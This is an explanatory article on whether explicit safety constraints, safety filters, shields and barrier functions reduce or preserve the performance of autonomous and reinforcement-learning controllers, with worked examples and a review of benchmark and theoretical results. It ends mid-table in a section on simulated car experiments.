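# Do explicit safety constraints improve or hinder autonomous control systems?

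## Controllers, safety constraints and how they are compared

An explicit safety constraint is a stated condition on what a machine may do while an automatic controller runs it. For example, a factory robot might have to stay a minimum distance from workers, or a drone might have to stay inside a defined region of airspace. The constraint is separate from the task. The robot's task is to move parts, and the minimum distance restricts how it may do so.

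Engineers write such limits down because a controller that can do a difficult job is often too complicated to prove safe as a whole. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists verification and certification among the largest barriers to autonomous control in aircraft, road vehicles, medical devices and nuclear plants. In commercial aviation, designers must show that the safety constraints hold under any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. A short list of limits and a small program that enforces them are usually easier to check than the controller itself.

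The limits may reduce performance, however. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes prototype self-driving cars that could not find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the exit ramp instead. Engineers disagree about how typical that is. Some argue that constraints reduce performance because they remove options from the controller and interrupt its plans. Others argue that a constraint that rules out only truly unsafe actions does not reduce the performance a safe machine could achieve, and may even help it learn. A third group prefers to discourage danger rather than forbid it, by subtracting a penalty from the controller's score.

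### The parts of a control system

A simple example is a cart that rolls along a straight track towards a wall and must stop before reaching it. Its *state* is the set of numbers sufficient to predict its motion, here the distance *d* to the wall and the speed *v* towards it. Its *action*, or "input" in control engineering, is an acceleration *u* between −*a* (full braking) and +*a* (full throttle). A *controller*, or policy, is a rule that turns the current state into an action many times a second. A *model* predicts the next state from the current state and the action. No model is exact, and engineers group all the differences between prediction and reality, such as those caused by worn brakes or a slippery track, into a term called the *disturbance*.

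In *reinforcement learning* nobody writes the policy by hand. A learning program, the agent, tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a number after each one, the *reward*. It then adjusts its policy so as to collect more. The sum of the rewards over a run is the *return*, often with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a small simulated drone to follow a figure of eight. At each step the drone earned up to one point, and it earned less the further it was from the path. With 50 steps a second for five seconds and no discounting, a perfect flight would have scored 250.

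During *training*, the agent explores and its policy changes; during *deployment*, it does the job with the finished policy. A constraint can act in either phase or in both. An agent that starts with no information about walls learns about them by hitting them. These collisions do no physical damage in a simulator but are expensive on a real track.

### Why "not yet crashed" is not the same as safe

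The cart's constraint is simply *d* ≥ 0. Whether the cart can go on satisfying it is another matter. Braking at the full rate *a* from speed *v* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*, so the cart can stop in time only if

v² ≤ 2ad.

With brakes that deliver 2 m/s² and a wall 4 m away, the cart's highest safe speed is 4 m/s. If the cart is moving at 5 m/s at that distance, it still satisfies the constraint because it has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent a collision. Even with full braking from that point, it hits the wall one second later at 3 m/s.

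Control theorists therefore distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that is not itself a failure. The *safe set* contains only the states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure for ever, so it is smaller and excludes states like 4 m and 5 m/s. Its defining property is controlled invariance, which means that from any state in the set, at least one available action keeps the system in the set.

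For the cart, one line of algebra gives the largest possible safe set, but most machines need a numerical method. The standard one, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, works backwards from the failures over a grid of states, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hsu and colleagues put its practical limit at about six variables, and the simulated drone above has twelve. When the method is impractical, engineers settle for a smaller safe set that they can compute. They shrink it further if they distrust the model, for example by planning for weaker brakes than the cart has. How much such margins reduce performance is one of the main points in dispute.

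### Hard constraints, soft constraints and penalties

A *hard constraint* must hold at every moment, while a *soft constraint* can be violated at a specified penalty. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formulation. The designer writes a hard constraint as g(x, u) ≤ 0, where x is the state and u is the action. A soft constraint relaxes this to g(x, u) ≤ ε and adds a penalty for the slack ε to the objective that the controller minimises. On the cart's track, staying clear of the wall would be a hard constraint, and staying out of the half-metre strip in front of it, which passengers dislike entering, would be a soft one.

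Engineers soften constraints partly because an optimisation with hard constraints sometimes has no solution. For example, a gust may push a drone so far past a limit that no action can bring it back within one step, and the program then returns no command. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues softened the limits on their drone's state for this reason. The drone broke those limits in 0.22% of training steps and never in the final simulated tests. Many "hard" limits in published experiments are slightly softened in this way.

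A *penalty* reduces the agent's reward whenever it does something unsafe, but doesn't block the action. Whether the trained policy respects the safety limit depends on the size of the penalty and how well the agent learned, although for some problems a large enough penalty has the same effect as a hard limit.

The *constrained Markov decision process*, common in reinforcement learning, also causes confusion because of its name. In this formulation, the agent maximises its return subject to a budget on the expected total of safety costs. If a crash costs one unit and the budget is 0.01 per run, a cart that hits the wall once in a hundred runs is within its budget. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects that such budgets permit rare catastrophes by design. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier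 Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) likewise calls the budget weaker than a limit that binds at every step, and distinguishes both from a chance constraint, which requires the system to stay safe throughout with at least a stated probability. A result about a budget therefore may not hold for a hard constraint.

### Four ways to enforce a constraint

*Model predictive control* builds the limits into the controller. At every step a computer does the following:

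1. It measures the state and uses the model to search for the best sequence of actions over a short horizon.
2. It admits only sequences that satisfy the constraints at each step and end in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill.
3. It applies the first action, throws the rest away and starts again from the new state.

Much of the protection against collisions comes from the condition on the final state. The simulated drone's optimiser looked 20 steps ahead, or 0.4 seconds. A cart at 5 m/s covers only 2 m in that time, so a plan of that length starting 4 m from the wall can be collision-free even though a collision is already certain. Requiring the plan to end in a safe state rules out such a plan.

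The other three methods leave the task to a *nominal controller*, which may not account for safety, and place a *safety filter* between it and the machine. (Aerospace engineers call this run-time assurance.) The filter monitors each proposed action and intervenes when the action is unsafe. Oh and colleagues define a perfect filter as one that outputs only actions that keep the system inside the largest safe set, and that leaves a proposed action unchanged if it already does so. Filters are called *permissive* if they come close to this standard and *conservative* if they block many harmless actions as well as unsafe ones.

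A *control barrier function* gives a filter that corrects actions gently. The designer finds a function h that is zero or positive exactly on a safe set, and limits how fast h may fall. For a machine whose motion follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u (here f and g describe the dynamics), the filter solves a small optimisation at each step:

minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² over the available actions u,

subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

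The optimization finds the action closest to the nominal one, u_nom, among those under which h falls no faster than α allows. The permitted rate of fall approaches zero as h does, so the system can approach the edge of the safe set without crossing it. Because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u, this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve very quickly.

For the cart, a suitable h is the clearance that would remain after an emergency stop, h = d − v²/2a. If α simply multiplies h by a constant k, the condition becomes u ≤ −a + kah/v. At the edge, where h = 0, only full braking satisfies it. Farther away, the limit depends on k. At 4 m and 3 m/s, the clearance is 1.75 m. With k = 1 per second, the filter requires braking at 0.83 m/s² or more, whereas with k = 5 it allows full throttle. Both settings keep the cart from hitting the wall, so an experiment that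 finds that barrier functions reduce performance may only be showing the effect of a cautious k.

The quadratic program can also have no solution. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) reports that one barrier-based method broke the safety limit eight times in 100 simulated trials because the program had no solution. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calls for a fallback when the optimisation fails, as well as up-to-date estimates of the state.

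A *shield* is a filter that a program computes in advance from a model, usually one with finitely many states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the computation as a backward search. The program first marks the failures, then marks every state in which every action could lead to a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no new states to mark. For example, suppose the cart chooses each second whether to brake at 2 m/s², coast, or accelerate at 2 m/s². If it is 2 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, even braking carries it 3 m in the next second, so the search marks that state in its first round. If it is 7 m away and moving at 6 m/s, braking for a second brings it to the state just marked, 2 m away at 4 m/s. Coasting and accelerating are no better, so the second round marks this state too.

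Once the table exists, the shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-shield* replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe, perhaps with a fixed action such as braking, the simple option that *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests. Where safety cannot be guaranteed, Könighofer and colleagues also allow shields that admit an action if the risk of failure within a set number of steps can stay below a threshold. All of these shields require a model of what is dangerous, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on the technique, names as the main downside. A shield gives no protection against a hazard that the model omits.

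*Switching to a backup controller* requires a manoeuvre that reliably ends somewhere safe, but no explicit map of the safe set. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic cycle. The filter simulates the nominal controller for one control interval, then the backup until it has finished. If the whole simulated path stays within the constraints and ends in a safe resting state, the filter allows the nominal action. Otherwise, the backup takes over. Provided the model is right, the backup is sure to work because the previous check confirmed it.

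The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters is a filter of this kind, with a human pilot as the nominal controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity and the aircraft fell into a dive. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the Arizona desert.

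Such a filter interferes less often when its backup is better. If the cart's backup brakes at only 1 m/s², the filter holds it to 2.8 m/s at a distance of 4 m, although the brakes would allow 4 m/s. Kim and colleagues measure interference with the filter-inactive set, the states in which the nominal action passes unchanged. A larger set means fewer interventions for the same guarantee. They show that searching for the latest moment when the backup could still take over, instead of testing only the next interval, can enlarge the set.

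### Measuring performance, robustness and trust

*Performance* is success at the task. Reinforcement learning studies mostly measure it by return, sometimes along with the share of runs that reach the goal. Control engineers more often report time to the goal, energy or accumulated cost. Studies report safety separately, using measures such as the number of violations or the smallest value that the barrier function reached. Some also measure smoothness, because a controller that keeps proposing actions the filter rejects can make commands switch rapidly back and forth, which is known as *chattering*. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measure chattering by the rate at which commands change.

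These measures can move in opposite directions, and the reward may or may not include safety. A cart scored only on arrival time gets a better score if it hits the wall at speed than if it slows down, but the same run scores very badly if the reward also penalizes damage.

*Robustness* is how well a system maintains safety and performance under conditions that its model did not predict. A robust guarantee covers every disturbance up to a stated size, while a probabilistic one covers all but a small fraction of cases. For stability, Schoellig and colleagues require the system's distance from its target to be at most the sum of a term that decays over time and a term that grows with the largest disturbance. All these guarantees depend on the assumed size of the disturbance, which can be hard to determine. On a real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found a worst prediction error of 0.1267,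 about six times the figure in simulation. They judged many of the large errors to be outliers and designed the filter for 0.0515, so the guarantee did not cover the largest errors they recorded.

The word *trust* has two meanings here. Engineers mean assurance, which Hobbs and colleagues define as "justified confidence that the system functions as intended". Engineers support it with proofs, tests and operating records. Psychologists and operators mean an attitude, measured by questionnaires and by whether people leave the system switched on. A system can have excellent assurance and still irritate users enough that they disable it, or have poor assurance and users who are happy to leave it on.

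### Three comparisons under one name

The sentence "the constraint cost ten per cent" can rest on any of three comparisons, and the answers differ.

Theorists usually compare the best possible controller under the constraint with the best possible controller without it. Removing options cannot raise the maximum, so in this comparison a constraint either lowers performance or makes no difference. The size of the loss depends on the objective. A cart that coasts from 4 m at 4 m/s reaches the wall in one second, while one that brakes fully takes two. If only arrival time counts, the constraint makes the best controller one second slower. If the score also penalises a wrecked cart heavily enough, the best unconstrained controller brakes too, and the constraint makes no difference. Oh and colleagues prove that filtering need not reduce performance, but they compare against the best policy that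 never fails, which leaves out any performance lost by requiring safety.

An engineer with a working controller will want to know how adding a safety filter changes its performance. Someone about to train a new controller will want to compare training with the constraint to training without it. The simulated drone experiment allows both comparisons because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested each trained controller with the filter on and off.

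| How the controller was trained | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| With the filter | 214.1 | 31.2 |

Switching the filter on reduced the ordinarily trained controller's return by about 10%. When both controllers flew with the filter on, the one trained with it had a return about 7% higher than the ordinarily trained one. When each flew under the conditions it was trained for, the controller trained with the filter had a return about 4% lower. All three figures are correct, so people with different views of the filter could each cite one in support.

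The returns with the filter on varied by 14 to 17 points across training runs and starting positions, as much as the gap between the two controllers. Training "with the filter" also included a penalty for each correction and a safe starting position for each run, so the benefit did not come from the filter alone. The position limits were 5% tighter than the figure of eight that the drone had to follow, so no controller that obeyed them could get a perfect score. The result of 31.2 shows that a controller can come to depend on its filter and fly very badly without it.

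*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports a difference in the same direction. Agents trained under a shield did better than agents given one only after training, because the latter may have learned an unsafe strategy that the shield then keeps overriding. The paper calls these two arrangements pre-shielding and post-shielding. Könighofer and colleagues use the same terms for whether the shield acts before or after the agent chooses an action, so a result about training can easily be mistaken for one about the order in which the shield and agent act.

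Even a well-chosen comparison can be unfair in its details. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, reran published studies of safe reinforcement learning using the original code. In some studies, only the safe agents had started from easier positions. In others, the ordinary agents had to learn to recover from crashes that no real vehicle would survive, or the researchers had tuned their own method's settings and left the other method's at the default. Once Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all the improvement the studies had credited to the safety method disappeared.

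## The case that constraints cost performance

The basic argument that constraints reduce performance is mathematical. A constraint removes options, which cannot raise the maximum score and must lower it if every top-scoring controller breaks the constraint. Many engineers who hold this view build safe controllers themselves. They accept some loss of performance for safety but want to keep it small.

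### The subset argument

Let Π be the set of all controllers that a machine could run, Π_safe the set of those that satisfy the constraint, and J(π) the return that controller π earns. Every member of Π_safe also belongs to Π, so

max J(π) over Π_safe ≤ max J(π) over Π.

Nobody disputes the inequality. Applying it to a real machine takes four further premises:

1. The constraint only removes options and leaves the machine and its task as they were.
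2. The score measures what the owner wants.
3. The model used to choose the controller is right.
4. The search finds the best controller in each set.

A safety limit may allow a system to operate where it otherwise could not. For example, a factory might let a speed-limited robot work beside people but keep a faster one behind a fence. The slower robot could then do jobs that the faster one could not.

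A score that leaves out damage makes reckless controllers look good, as with the cart that gets a better arrival time by hitting the wall. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) gives a subtler example. In its simulations, a system has to reach a target while avoiding an unsafe region with a slit in it. The classical formulation minimises expected cost while keeping the probability of staying safe above a chosen level. Lowering that level did not reduce the cost of the runs that stayed safe. Any reduction in overall cost therefore came from runs that failed, and few owners would count that as better performance.

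When the model is inaccurate, a constrained plan can outperform an unconstrained one. If the cart's model assumes brakes of 2 m/s² but the real brakes deliver 1 m/s², the plan with the highest predicted return brakes as late as the model allows, and the cart hits the wall. A speed limit calculated for brakes that weak would have let the cart stop in time. If crashes count against the score, the limit raises the actual return even though it lowers the predicted one.

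Reinforcement learning often fails to find the best available policy. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained seven safe-learning methods and one unconstrained agent on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They called a policy safe if its average safety cost per run stayed below 25, so the constraint was a budget and not a hard limit. In one task, a small robot travels between goals in an arena full of hazards. At the middle difficulty, the unconstrained agent averaged a reward of 30.0, while the best constrained agent averaged 73.3 and stayed within its budget. The unconstrained agent could have used the same policy, but its training found a far worse one. Avoiding hazards does not explain the gap, because another method earned 61.3 with a safety cost of 126.9, about five times the budget.

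The inequality is about the best possible controllers, so results like this do not refute it. They do mean comparing two trained agents is a poor test of it, whichever agent wins.

### The price of a tighter limit

The subset argument shows that a constraint can lower the best achievable score, but not by how much. Economists and control engineers measure the effect with the *shadow price*, or Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which that score rises as the limit loosens.

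Suppose a cart on a long track earns one point for each metre it covers per second and pays for energy in proportion to the square of its speed. At speed v its score is

f(v) = v − 0.1v².

Without a limit, the best speed is 5, where the score is 2.5. If a rule requires v ≤ 3, the best the cart can do is to travel at exactly 3, for a score of 2.1. To find the price of the rule, subtract a charge λ for each unit of speed above the limit:

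L(v, λ) = v − 0.1v² − λ(v − 3).

The right λ is the penalty per unit of speed that makes 3 the cart's best speed even without the limit. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives λ = 1 − 0.2v, which is 0.4 at v = 3. Relaxing the limit by 0.1 should therefore gain about 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The exact gain is f(3.1) − f(3) = 2.139 − 2.1 = 0.039.

| Speed limit | Best speed | Score | Loss caused by the limit | Shadow price |
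|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

A limit of 6 does not lower the score, because the cart would not have gone that fast anyway. Such a limit is not *binding*. Once a limit binds, each further tightening lowers the score by more. Going from 3 to 2 loses 0.5, whereas going from 3 to 4 gains only 0.3. A limit of 4.5, a tenth below the cart's preferred speed, lowers the score by 1%, and a limit of 2.5 lowers it by 25%. People who report that constraints barely reduce performance and people who report large losses may have worked with limits at different points on such a curve.

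Trained agents show a similar pattern. Tomilin and colleagues retrained one method with safety budgets of 15, 25 and 35. During training, the method learns a multiplier that raises the penalty for unsafe behaviour whenever the agent exceeds its budget. The reward fell much more when the budget was cut from 25 to 15 than it rose when the budget was increased to 35.

*SafeMind* (2026), a study of four-legged robots, varied a setting that makes the controller more cautious. Raising it from 0.5 to 3.0 cut the violation rate from 1.82% to 0.58%, but energy use rose by about 5% and the average tracking error rose from 2.4 to 2.9 cm. Raising it again to 5.0 cut the violation rate by only another 0.17 percentage points, while energy use rose by a further 8% and the error reached 3.3 cm.

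A designer can also fix the trade-off between safety and performance in advance. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* does this by setting a weight, λ, and letting the controller find the level of safety that is optimal for that weight. This makes the trade-off explicit, although someone still has to choose λ.

### Tests that hide the cost

Many experiments find that safe agents lose no reward, but those who expect constraints to reduce performance argue that the choice of task often guarantees this result. If a crash ends the run or carries a large enough penalty, the highest-scoring policy already avoids crashes, so the constraint can't lower the best achievable score. Outside the laboratory, safety rules often exist because people have something to gain by breaking them. Roads have speed limits because drivers gain by going faster, and doctors work under dose limits because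 a larger dose may do more against the disease while harming the patient in other ways. In such cases, a controller scored only on the task does better by breaking the rule.

Tomilin and colleagues designed their tasks so that high reward usually brings a high safety cost. In one task, a robot earns reward by circling a point at a set radius, but part of that circle lies outside the permitted area. At the hardest level, the unconstrained agent followed the circle across the boundary and averaged a reward of 127.5. The best agent that stayed within the limit on safety cost had to follow a tighter loop and averaged 57.7. In another task, a simulated humanoid has to walk forward under a speed limit. Even at the easiest level, the best agent within the cost limit earned 2,443, while the unconstrained agent earned 5,376.

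Part of these large losses may come from poor training rather than from the constraint itself. On a block-pushing task with the standard settings, the method that learns a multiplier earned a reward of 26.6, nearly 60% less than the unconstrained agent's 64.5. In separate, shorter runs, reducing how far each training update could change the policy raised the constrained agent's reward to 81.2, still within budget. The researchers did not retune the unconstrained agent in the same way, so the true gap on this task is unknown.

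Even in this benchmark, the unconstrained agent already meets the constraint in some tasks. At the easiest level of a task that involves walking under a low ceiling, it averaged a safety cost of 20.2, within the budget of 25, and a reward of 5,230. The method with the learned multiplier achieved a reward of only 2,793. Because the budget allowed the better policy, the shortfall must have come from the training method or from chance differences between runs.

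The criticism also applies in reverse, because a benchmark designed to make safety and reward conflict will show a conflict. Neither kind of benchmark measures how often the two conflict in real aircraft, cars or factories.

### The extra loss from enforcement

Even when a constraint itself barely reduces performance, the filter that enforces it can reduce performance more, because it replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one, which may not be the best safe one. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) analysed this problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* for Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run value of each action in each state and picks the action with the highest value. Even assuming that the agent had learned these values perfectly for all safe actions, replacing an unsafe choice with the nearest safe action could give a worse result than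 choosing the best safe action.

Suppose a drone's preferred action is one unit of sideways thrust, x, and one unit of upward thrust, y, but a safety limit requires x + y ≤ 1. Errors in height matter nine times as much as errors to the side, so the performance loss from departing from the preferred action is (x − 1)² + 9(y − 1)². A safety filter that chooses the nearest permitted action reduces both thrusts equally, giving x = 0.5 and y = 0.5, for a loss of 2.5. The best permitted action keeps most of the upward thrust, with x = 0.1 and y = 0.9, for a loss of 0.9. The safety limit therefore accounts for 0.9 of the filter's loss, and the filter's way of measuring closeness adds the other 1.6.

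Gros and colleagues did not estimate how large such losses are in practice, and they expected the size to vary from problem to problem. As a remedy, they propose searching the safe actions directly for the one with the highest learned value. Their finding is therefore evidence against adding a filter to a controller that does not account for it, not against constraints in general. This is consistent with Oh and colleagues' theorem that filtering need not lower the return.

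The direct search can be too slow for a machine that must act many times a second. In *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, Lin and Xu (2026) keep the quick calculation but measure distance differently, so that changes that would greatly reduce the long-run value count as larger. When the value function is quadratic, as in the drone example, their filter finds exactly the best safe action. For other value functions that are smooth and curved enough, they prove a limit on the remaining loss.

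Several recent control papers start from a conflict between safety and performance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning Control with Optimality and Stability Guarantees*, note that the best unconstrained control law generally violates the safety constraint. Engineers then turn to barrier functions, which give a fast but sub-optimal answer. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) adds that a safety filter may weaken the nominal controller's stability, meaning its tendency to settle at its target. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) attributes the conflict to splitting the work between a component that pursues the task and another that corrects it, with neither optimising safety and performance together.

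Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026), in *Layered Safety*, treat a robot's safety margin and its task performance as goals that no controller can maximise at once. They compare filters by their *Pareto front*, the set of designs for which any gain in one goal means a loss in the other. Moving along a front trades performance for safety, but a filter whose whole front lies behind another's loses performance with no gain in safety.

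In most of these papers the conflict is a premise that motivates a new method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control* (Tayal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does compare methods, testing a controller that minimises cost under a hard safety constraint against others in three case studies. This controller stayed safe in every test, as did a planner combined with a barrier function, but the planner had higher costs, and the gap grew as the systems became more complex. Both had to avoid the same failures, so the difference in cost comes from how safety was enforced. Two other methods that only encouraged safety had lower safety rates.

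### A ceiling on the lost return

An engineer who adds a filter to a working controller would like to know in advance how much return is at risk. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, give a bound for policies that choose their actions with some randomness:

J(filtered) ≥ J(nominal) − √2·γ·ε·√δ / (1 − γ)².

The symbols have the following meanings:

- J is the expected discounted return, with or without the filter, and γ is the discount factor.
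- ε is the largest *advantage*, in absolute size, that any action has under the nominal policy. The advantage of an action is the return it leads to minus the policy's average return from the same state.
- δ is an upper limit on how far the filter changes the choice of action in any state. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

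The proof first uses a standard inequality to convert δ into a limit of √(δ/2) on the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions. It then uses a lemma about pairs of policies to limit the difference in return to 2γε/(1 − γ)² times that distance. The same limit applies to any improvement in return from a filter.

Suppose γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, which means that the filter changes the policy only slightly. The bound then permits a loss of √2 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted return cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the permitted loss is about 14 times the maximum possible return. The bound rules out a total loss only when δ is below about 0.00005.

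The limit is loose mainly because of the square in the denominator, which a more direct calculation avoids. The difference in return equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage of the filtered actions, and that average cannot exceed 2ε times the total variation distance. The limit becomes √2·ε·√δ/(1 − γ), or about 14 with the same numbers. A guarantee of losing at most 14 points out of a possible 100 is useful, though the actual loss could be zero.

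Both versions also require δ to be finite, which Jun and Joa assume. Many filters output a single action where the nominal policy would have drawn from a continuous range. The divergence is then infinite, and neither formula gives a limit.

The accompanying experiment does not isolate the filter's effect on performance either. Jun and Joa simulated a car that had to reach any of four parking spaces. The nominal policy averaged a return of 528 in a car park without obstacles. The average fell to 366 when they added obstacles, including a wall across the policy's preferred route, and used their filter, planning two seconds ahead. Some of that 31% drop came from having to drive around obstacles, which would have lowered any controller's return.

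Comparing filters in the same car park is more informative. With a simpler filter, which followed only the policy's top-ranked route, the car averaged 213 points and stopped short of the wall in all 50 trials, but never reached a space. With Jun and Joa's filter, which considered all four routes at once, it parked in all 50. Neither filter allowed a collision, so the obstacles and the rule against hitting them cannot explain the 153-point difference.

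## The case that constraints cost nothing and can help

Engineers who expect no loss from constraints usually assume that the machine has to be safe anyway. If nobody would accept a controller that crashes, a constraint that rules out only crashes removes nothing useful. In October 2025, Oh and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem about reinforcement learning. Process engineers had reached a related view in the 1970s, because a controller with a plant's limits written into it could run the plant closer to those limits and make it more profitable.

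### A task in which failure is ruled out

The theorem concerns a *safety-critical Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state, a reward for each action and a discount factor. Oh and colleagues add a set of failure states, F, and look for the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

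Pr(the state is outside F at every time) = 1.

A policy that crashes once in a million runs does not qualify.

Under this condition, Ω* denotes the largest safe set, and an action is safe in a state s of Ω* if every possible next state is also in Ω*. A perfect filter is a function φ whose output φ(s, a) is always a safe action, with φ(s, a) = a if a is already safe. The definition doesn't specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one, so a filter that brakes hard whenever the proposed action is unsafe can be as perfect as one that picks the nearest safe action.

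Oh and colleagues then define a *filtered process*, which treats the filter as part of the agent's environment. When the agent proposes action a, the system moves as if the agent had chosen φ(s, a), and the agent receives the reward for that action. The agent needs no information about the filter.

### Why the best safe return stays the same

The theorem makes three claims:

1. *Safe learning.* The system stays in Ω* throughout training, however bad the agent's proposals are.
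2. *Convergence.* If a learning algorithm is guaranteed to converge on ordinary decision processes with fixed rules and bounded rewards, it also converges on the filtered process.
3. *Optimality.* Suppose a policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered process. Run through the same filter, it is safe and comes within ε of the best return that any safe policy can earn.

Learning is safe by the definition of the filter. The algorithm converges if it still explores enough, because the filtered process is itself a decision process with fixed rules and bounded rewards, so the existing convergence proofs apply.

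The cart from earlier illustrates optimality. Each second it can coast, or it can brake or accelerate at 2 m/s². Suppose it is 9 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s. If it brakes for a second, it will be 6 m away at 2 m/s, and if it coasts, it will be 5 m away at 4 m/s. It can still stop before the wall in both cases. If it accelerates, it will be 4 m away at 6 m/s and need 9 m to stop, so acceleration is unsafe.

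Suppose a cart's best safe return is 5 after braking and 8 after coasting. If the designer removes acceleration from the cart's possible actions, the cart coasts and earns 8. The designer could instead keep all three actions and add a filter that replaces acceleration with braking. Proposing to accelerate or brake is then worth 5 and proposing to coast is worth 8, so the best return is still 8.

The same reasoning works in every state. Each proposal leads to some safe action, so no proposal can earn more than the best safe action. Each safe action passes through unchanged, so the best one is always available. If Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as safety allows,

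max over all a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe a of Q(s, a).

The formal proof uses this equality to show that both processes have the same *Bellman operator*, a calculation that updates the estimated value of each state from the estimated values of the states that can follow it. With a discount factor below 1, repeating this calculation leads to the same values whatever the initial estimates, so the best returns of the two processes are equal.

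This is consistent with Gros and colleagues' finding that a filter can choose a worse action than necessary. An agent trained without the filter might propose accelerating, and the filter would make it brake, giving a return of 5. An agent trained with the filter learns that proposing acceleration yields only 5, so it learns to coast instead. Oh and colleagues therefore advise using the same filter in training and deployment.

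### What the theorem assumes and compares

The proof assumes a non-empty safe set, training runs that all start inside it, bounded rewards, and rules that do not change over time. It also assumes a perfect filter that stays fixed.

Some of these conditions are hard to meet. Engineers often model gusts and sensor errors with a bell curve, which gives even enormous disturbances a tiny but nonzero probability. Under that model, a gust could carry a drone from any position into any obstacle, so no policy is safe with probability 1 and the safe set is empty. The theorem therefore applies only where disturbances have a maximum size. In addition, practical filters only approximate the perfect one, and a filter that blocks safe actions can lower the best available return.

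Later projects train with filters that do not meet all the conditions. *FAITH* (2026) restates the equivalence for a perfect filter, then applies filtered training to systems with many variables. Its filter learns from data alongside the task policy, so the rules the policy faces can change during training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for competitive games. Its filter looks for the action closest to the proposed one that a learned safety estimate accepts, and uses a learned fallback if it finds none. Because the same filter operates during training and play, the robots can learn tactics that avoid needless overrides. The theorem gives reason to expect good results from learned filters like these, but does not guarantee them.

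Even with a perfect filter, the comparison is with the best safe policy, as Oh and colleagues state explicitly. In the notation of the subset argument,

best return in the filtered process = max J over Π_safe ≤ max J over Π.

The theorem proves the equality, and the subset argument gives the inequality. The two are compatible, and the theorem does not limit the gap between the best safe policy and the best policy overall. If safety makes the cart arrive a second later, the delay with a perfect filter is still one second.

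Oh and colleagues call it a misconception that safety filtering must limit performance. They are right about machines for which no gain could justify a failure. The theorem does not help someone who would accept a small risk of a crash in return for speed, because their question is about the inequality.

### The experiments with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested filtered training on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of safe-learning tasks. In the *Goal* task, the car earned reward for getting closer to a fixed target, plus a bonus for reaching it. It had to avoid four pillars and stay inside a square wall. In the *Circle* task, it earned reward for driving fast along the edge of a circle and again had to stay inside a square wall.

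The car's sensors supplied 72 readings in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many for an exact calculation of the safe set. The researchers instead trained a safety policy to avoid failure as well as it could, along with a neural network that estimated how safe each state was. They used these to build two filters:

- The *rollout-based filter* simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the safety policy. It allowed the action only if the car could reach a known safe state, which here meant coming to a stop.
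- The *value-based filter* relied on the network's estimate of safety, which was sometimes wrong.

Oh and colleagues tested both filters with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used learning algorithm. They compared them with two baselines: SAC without a filter, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which learns under a safety budget. They trained each method five times with different random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. They show the results as curves, which give a ranking but not exact figures.

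| Method | Violations, Goal | Return, Goal | Violations, Circle | Return, Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout-based filter | None | Level with SAC | None | Highest |
| SAC with value-based filter | Fewer than either baseline | Level with SAC | Fewer than either baseline | Level with SAC |
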